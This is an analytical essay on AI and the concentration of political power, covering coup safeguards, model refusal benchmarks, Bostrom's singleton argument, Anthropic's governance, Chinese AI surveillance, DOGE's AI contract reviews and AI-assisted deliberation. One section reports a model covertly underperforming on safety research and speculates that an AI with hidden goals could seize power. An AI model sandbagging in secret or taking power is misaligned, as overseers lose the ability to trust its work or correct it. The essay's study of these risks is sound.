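The proposed safeguards are mostly meant to restore the need for many people's consent. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups. No one person should command enough military AI to seize the state, and armies should buy their AI from several suppliers. Independent auditors should have access to a model's internals and training data to check for hidden loyalties, and companies should have security that works even against their own senior executives. Legislatures and other branches of government should have their own capable AI.

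The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They hope that some would be awkward to undo, because a government cannot rewrite its supplier's terms alone, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never try without an easy opening. That hope seems reasonable for a country whose courts and legislature still work. The protections would do much less for people who already live under an autocrat, because he would choose the auditors.

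Later work by the same group puts more weight on slower changes. Hadshar updated *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, in December 2025, and in it she adds two routes to concentrated power besides a coup. A company or country might become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or AI-driven persuasion and secrecy might leave the public unable to see what is happening. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that month that gradual developments deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that once AI replaces officials, nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly, so checks on the executive weaken well before any coup.

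Hadshar also lists reasons to doubt the whole argument. AI may not speed up AI research enough to give anyone a lasting lead, and competition may give many groups equally good systems. Voters, courts and the press will fight to keep the power they have. Measures against one danger can also increase another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government to do so.

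### Whether the AI would obey

A ruler gains little from replacing soldiers with machines that won't obey him. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because developers will face pressure to make it respect laws and ethical norms. They worry that leaders will push for AI that is loyal to them, and that nobody knows how to specify what a system should do when, for example, a president and a supreme court disagree about what is legal.

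*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, responded to hundreds of requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take it from someone. In the second group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society.

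The models seem to treat taking power from a society as worse, but they still gave at least some help in more than half of those cases. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to about 35 percent across models, so a ruler could choose a compliant one. The requests were single messages that named no method, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how a model would act over months inside a ministry. A ruler with his own engineers could also train a model to stop refusing.

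A dictator might not be able to tell whether his AI's training had worked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, though the company did not find the exact cause. For a dictator, this would be worse than open refusal, because he might not learn that his air defenses were poor until he needed them. Soldiers also shirk and desert, but one at a time, whereas copies of one model share the same training and might all fail him at once. If the AI had hidden goals, it might help him take power and then keep it for itself.

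Control over the model also matters, and in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, neither side had full control. Anthropic resisted the government's demands over the use of its Claude models, and the government banned them. The law-review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that, by several accounts, Claude was still the main AI tool at US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, because the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to take it out. A ruler would want to end such dependence on a company, perhaps by rewriting the documents that companies use to shape their models' values. An article in Lawfare predicts that governments will try this because the documents do influence the models' behavior.

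### The safety case for centralization

Some people would accept a great concentration of power over AI because they fear that spreading it more widely would be worse. Hadshar describes their reasoning but disagrees with it. These people argue that a sole developer would not be tempted to skimp on safety to keep up with rivals, that a single dominant country would have no rival to fight in a great-power war, and that terrorists would find it harder to get help with biological weapons if only one organization had the most capable AI.

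In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. It could end arms races and solve other problems that rival states fail to solve, but a bad one might last indefinitely, with nobody outside to correct it.

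Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industry, but if anyone could have made one at home, a few murderous people in each country could have ruined every city. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a black ball. His main remedies are much stronger preventive policing, possibly with constant surveillance of everyone,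 and effective global governance. He recognizes that a tyrant could use the same surveillance, and treats the hypothesis as one consideration to weigh against others.

Neither argument supports monarchy, because both concern what a government can do and give no reason to leave the decision to one person whom nobody can vote out. An absolute ruler of one country would not reduce the global problem, and Yarvin's patchwork would make it worse, because any state in it could refuse to cooperate or fail to monitor its laboratories. Thiel, who fears that dread of technology will lead to a world government, at least addresses the kind of government these arguments could support. Someone persuaded by Bostrom should still want protection against the ruler's mistakes, which in a singleton would affect everyone.

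Hadshar responds to the safety case for centralization that regulation, international agreements and technical progress could also reduce these risks, and that a race to become the one party in control might encourage the reckless behavior that centralization is meant to prevent. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski objects that a few private companies are already coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced systems. His point is fair, but it doesn't show how to keep a truly dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

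### Democracies, laboratories and founders

The leaders of the American laboratories generally say that democracies should lead in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expected AI to favor health but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy and peace in the same way, so he thought democracies would have to work for that result. He proposed that a coalition of them secure the supply of chips, keep chips from their adversaries and gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to countries that joined. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for a similar coalition in a newspaper article that year.

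This plan gives elected governments very powerful tools and trusts them not to turn them on their own citizens. Amodei discussed that problem at more length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He would let democracies use AI for defense except in ways that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He would rule out mass surveillance of their own people and mass propaganda altogether. He thought autonomous weapons had legitimate uses but needed strict oversight, because a handful of people might otherwise command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also named AI companies, including his own, as possible threats, and doubted that ordinary corporate governance was "up to the task of governing AI companies".

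Hall replied within days in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), on his site Free Systems. Anthropic had just published a new version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall admired the document but compared its makers to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who wrote philosophy and favored religious tolerance but left nothing that bound his successors. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and can change it whenever it likes.

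Hall argues that a real constitution divides power and gives the powerful a reason to follow it. His example is England after 1688, when the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of its loans, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the rules. As a first step, he suggests that Anthropic create an outside board of five to seven people that could delay a model's release by 90 days for independent review.

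"Absolutist" overstates Anthropic's power, because courts can fine the company and legislatures can regulate it. Alexander's point that a larger state restrains Apple's executives applies to Anthropic too. Hall anticipates this objection, arguing that a company far ahead in AI might outthink its regulators and shape public opinion, so it has to be constrained before then. At present, chief executives also have to consider their staff. Writing about technology companies' political donations in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin quotes a former business-group leader who says they "fear their employees". That restraint would weaken as AI replaced the employees.

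When Hall wrote, Anthropic still selected its own board, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust was eventually due to choose a majority of its members. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

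This divides power more than Hall's comparison with Frederick suggests, since there are seven founders and the trust can choose directors they dislike. It also outlasts any one person. But the structure in the filing gives public shareholders almost no control, whereas Yarvin's original design at least let shareholders replace the chief executive through the board. The trust's powers can change by amendment. Hall wanted to give his board the authority to delay a model, but nobody outside the company has that authority.

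## Evidence from governments and experiments that have used AI

Most of the arguments about knowledge and power are predictions, because no country has yet had both a CEO-monarch and capable AI. The available evidence concerns things that resemble parts of the proposal. Economists have compared growth under democracy and autocracy, and measured what Chinese police gained from facial recognition. A businessman backed by the U.S. president tried to remake the federal government with a small team of engineers. Other governments have used AI to hear from more of their citizens.

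### Autocracies before AI

On average, countries have done better after adopting elections, which is evidence against the idea that putting one person in charge produces better results. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. They estimated that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its GDP per person is about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

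Democracies may be rich for reasons other than democracy. Countries also tend to democratize just after their economies have shrunk, so some of their later growth may be ordinary recovery. To allow for both problems, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted each country's income from its income in the previous four years, a fixed adjustment for each country and each year, and whether it was a democracy. In their preferred version, democracy adds about 0.79 percent to income in the first year. Roughly 96.3 percent of any gain carries over to the next year, so the yearly gains build up to 0.79 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent, in the long run. After 25 years the gain is about 17 percent. Their other ways of estimating the same equation gave gains of 9 to 30 percent.

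This method assumes that countries about to democratize weren't already going to grow faster for reasons their past income doesn't show. Acemoglu and colleagues call that a strong assumption. To check their result, they used regional waves of democratization, which depend less on any one country's prospects, and estimated an effect of about 25 percent.

Eberhardt raised the main challenge in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showing that the results were sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. His later paper, *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022), let the effect vary by country and found an average long-run gain of about 10 percent, at most half of the recent estimates. He still agrees, in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, that democracy causes growth, so the dispute is mostly about how much it helps and where.

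Yarvin could correctly reply that he never defended ordinary dictatorships and that none of these autocracies had shareholders or a board, but that leaves him with no track record to cite. Some autocracies have also done far better than the average. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2009 that one-party rule can have great advantages when led by "a reasonably enlightened group of people", as he thought China was.

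To measure how much individual leaders affect economic growth, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of those deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to shift after the deaths, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer people could restrain the leader. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later warned that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what the leader contributed. This is a problem for neocameralism, whose directors are supposed to judge the CEO-monarch by results, and AI would have to help them distinguish a ruler's skill from luck.

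### What Chinese police got from facial recognition

The best evidence on AI and autocracy is about protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They identified the contracts awarded to facial-recognition firms, 28,023 of which came from police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

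When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest may not have caused those purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in unrest linked to local weather. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it probably doesn't affect police software purchases three months later in any other way. With this method, the estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

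Police buy AI in places prone to unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI might make it appear to cause protests. To test whether the AI reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues examined whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the effect was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not have this effect.

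Beraja and colleagues also checked AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security. It made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that well-run cities both buy more software and have fewer protests. Past unrest by itself didn't change how people responded to the weather either. But cities didn't get the AI at random, and the basic estimate is only borderline statistically significant, though it becomes firmer after adjusting for population. News reports can also miss protests. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

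One of their smaller findings is that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that AI can replace some of the officers a ruler would otherwise have to rely on, though the change is far smaller than replacing an army with robots.

The firms also gained. After winning a first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, a firm produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 percent. Some of these were for shops and other private customers, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. This is some evidence that an autocracy can support a modern industry, but it covers only one industry,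 whose product the police wanted to buy.

The rest of the study is about holding power. Fewer protests could mean that people are content or that they are afraid of the cameras, and the data cannot show which. Some scholars argue that reports of local unrest help Beijing find out what its local officials are hiding. If so, a police force that gets better at preventing protests may leave the leadership more secure but worse informed, the danger that *Spirals of Delusion* described.

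The facial recognition data end before the spread of large language models, which can read what people write as well as recognize their faces. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had worked on sales material and code for a tool meant to find calls for protest on Western social media and report them to Chinese security services. OpenAI could not confirm that the authorities had used the tool. No comparable measurement of language models' effect on unrest exists yet.

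Elected governments buy surveillance systems too. Tech Policy Press describes research on six AI systems in democracies and autocracies, including American license-plate cameras and facial-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) warns that AI policing could push democracies toward authoritarianism, but argues that courts and lawmakers could still prevent this. The Chinese results make that warning more plausible, although they come from a country where courts are unlikely to stop the police from using the cameras.

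### DOGE

The United States has come closest to trying CEO-style government. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, within the president's own office. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, became its de facto leader. According to USAFacts' *What is going on with DOGE?*, agencies had to take in DOGE teams of at least four people and consult them about which contracts, grants and leases to cancel. Congress still controlled the budget, and the teams' formal role was to advise.

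One of these teams went to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started there on March 17. By his second day, he had written a first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts. ProPublica obtained the code, which sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model and asked whether the department could do without the service. Lavingia's label for contracts it could do without was "MUNCHABLE".

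The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It estimated that over a thousand of them were worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. ProPublica examined the prompts and found that the instructions were to spare only direct patient care, so the model also marked internet service for cancellation. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before canceling it and that staff had corrected the errors. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research, but could not establish how much the tool had influenced those decisions.

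A 2026 model would probably get the dollar values right. It would still need to account for surgeons' dependence on the people who maintain the machines, and the prompt didn't explain how the hospitals worked. Some staff understood this, but before Lavingia arrived, an internal email had told them to justify each threatened contract in no more than 255 characters.

DOGE also used AI on regulations and grants. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a DOGE tool was meant to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, and that an employee at the housing department, which had tried it, said it had misread the law several times. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, DOGE staff put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency ended more than 1,400 grants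 worth over $100 million in April 2025. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described this as the largest mass termination in the agency's history. PBS reported that she ruled in May 2026, after the grantees had been without the money for a year, that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no lawful authority to make them.

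Musk first talked of saving $2 trillion and later $1 trillion, according to PBS. DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the roughly $110 billion of that total attributed to contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), named after the web page where DOGE posted its results, reported that only 43 percent of the claimed contract savings came from contracts that agencies had terminated in whole or in part. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the claimed grant savings.

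Some of DOGE's individual savings claims are worse. It claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at military clinics after agreeing to leave the contract alone. It claimed $28 million from another, but the government then gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition. GAO examined 21 contracts on which DOGE had claimed more than $5.7 billion, and found that agencies had definitely freed up $77.8 million. More savings may follow because the Air Force lowered the ceiling on one contract by $3.75 billion, but an official there said it could go back up. The sample was too small to represent all the contracts. GAO also found possible savings that DOGE had not claimed, from a canceled subscription and an expired COVID-19 testing contract.

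Total federal spending rose from $6.95 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to Treasury figures reported by The New York Times and cited in The Daily Beast (2025). Those years don't exactly match the period when DOGE operated, and spending might have risen more without it. Most of the money goes to benefit programs such as Social Security and Medicare. Only Congress can cut those programs, as the libertarian Cato Institute noted in an analysis quoted by The Independent.

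The effect on staff was much larger. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of 249,000, according to the personnel director's count in The Washington Times (2026). That is about one in ten civilian employees. PBS reported that most departures were early retirements or attrition. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts also cost money, leaving little net saving. Some agencies soon rehired people, and the government posted over 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026).

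Musk left in May 2025 after legal setbacks and clashes with the cabinet (Michigan Public, 2025). The temporary organization at the center of DOGE reached its scheduled end on July 4, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several of its former staff still work in the government, but that officials have been reversing cuts and bringing workers back.

In 2012 Yarvin proposed a program called RAGE, for "retire all government employees", which commentators often describe as a forerunner of DOGE. But by May 2025, The Washington Post was reporting that he scorned DOGE. He complained that it, like the rest of Trump's second term, did too little. The plan he later gave McCormack would have removed perhaps nine-tenths of the staff, compared with about a tenth in DOGE's first year.

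He has a point about the constraints. Musk could not change the budget, cabinet secretaries could overrule him, judges blocked some of his decisions, and he answered to an elected president who could not legally be elected again. His role was closer to a consultant's than a chief executive's, so the failure to cut total spending is very weak evidence of what a CEO-monarch could do.

But the constraints don't explain all the failures, because some of the mistakes were the administration's own. Lavingia's review covered only the opening pages of each contract and produced the false $34 million figure. The administration set a 30-day deadline for reviewing contracts, when the VA had at least 76,000 of them. DOGE also kept claiming savings from a contract it had agreed to keep. A small, confident team with the ruler's backing could make these mistakes under any constitution, and more power would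 have let it act on them faster.

The public knows about many of these errors because reporters obtained the code and GAO, which audits for Congress, compared the claims with the records. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions. A CEO-monarch with only a rubber-stamp parliament could have kept relying on the savings DOGE listed on its "Wall of Receipts" without learning of the errors.

### Using AI to hear from voters

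Weyl, Yarvin's opponent in the New York debate, thinks democracies should use new technology to find agreement among people with different views. He and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, set out this program in *Plurality* (2024), written with a large group of online contributors. Much of it draws on Taiwan, where students occupied the parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China. Afterwards, civic-minded programmers worked with the government on a consultation process called vTaiwan.

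Its best-known tool, Polis, asks people to write short statements and to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement, so people have little reason to pick fights. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that appeal across the groups. When Taiwan was debating Uber in 2015, supporters and opponents shared concerns about passengers' safety and insurance, and the government used those points in its new rules. Polis was using fairly simple statistics, well before ChatGPT existed.

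In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues and that about 80 percent had led to some government action. But ministers could ignore the results, and they came to use the process less. It is also unclear which decisions they would have made anyway.

Google DeepMind tested a more ambitious system, the "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought people could reach legitimate agreement by reasoning together on equal terms. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The group chooses among the drafts with the most predicted support, criticizes the winner,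 and then chooses among revised versions.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When groups compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views also tended to move closer together. The revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms, which suggests the system wasn't just writing up the majority opinion. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

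A result of 56 to 44 is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The groups communicated only in writing. The system did not check facts or keep the discussion on topic, so a group could agree on something false. The researchers chose the questions. The answers had no practical consequences, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept a statement that cost them money. Whoever controlled the model could also bias its drafts.

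Governments have since tried related tools on real decisions. In early 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents about the area's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, which is a high turnout for local planning, but they were self-selected. A Google team used a language model to summarize roughly 4,000 proposals. In May 2025, the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials who read the responses themselves.

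Software that sorts letters faster is useful to any government, including an autocracy, but an autocrat would have more trouble getting honest letters. People in Bowling Green can criticize the mayor's plans without fear of punishment, while a resident of a Chinese city has to consider who will read her answer and whether the cameras outside have recorded her face.
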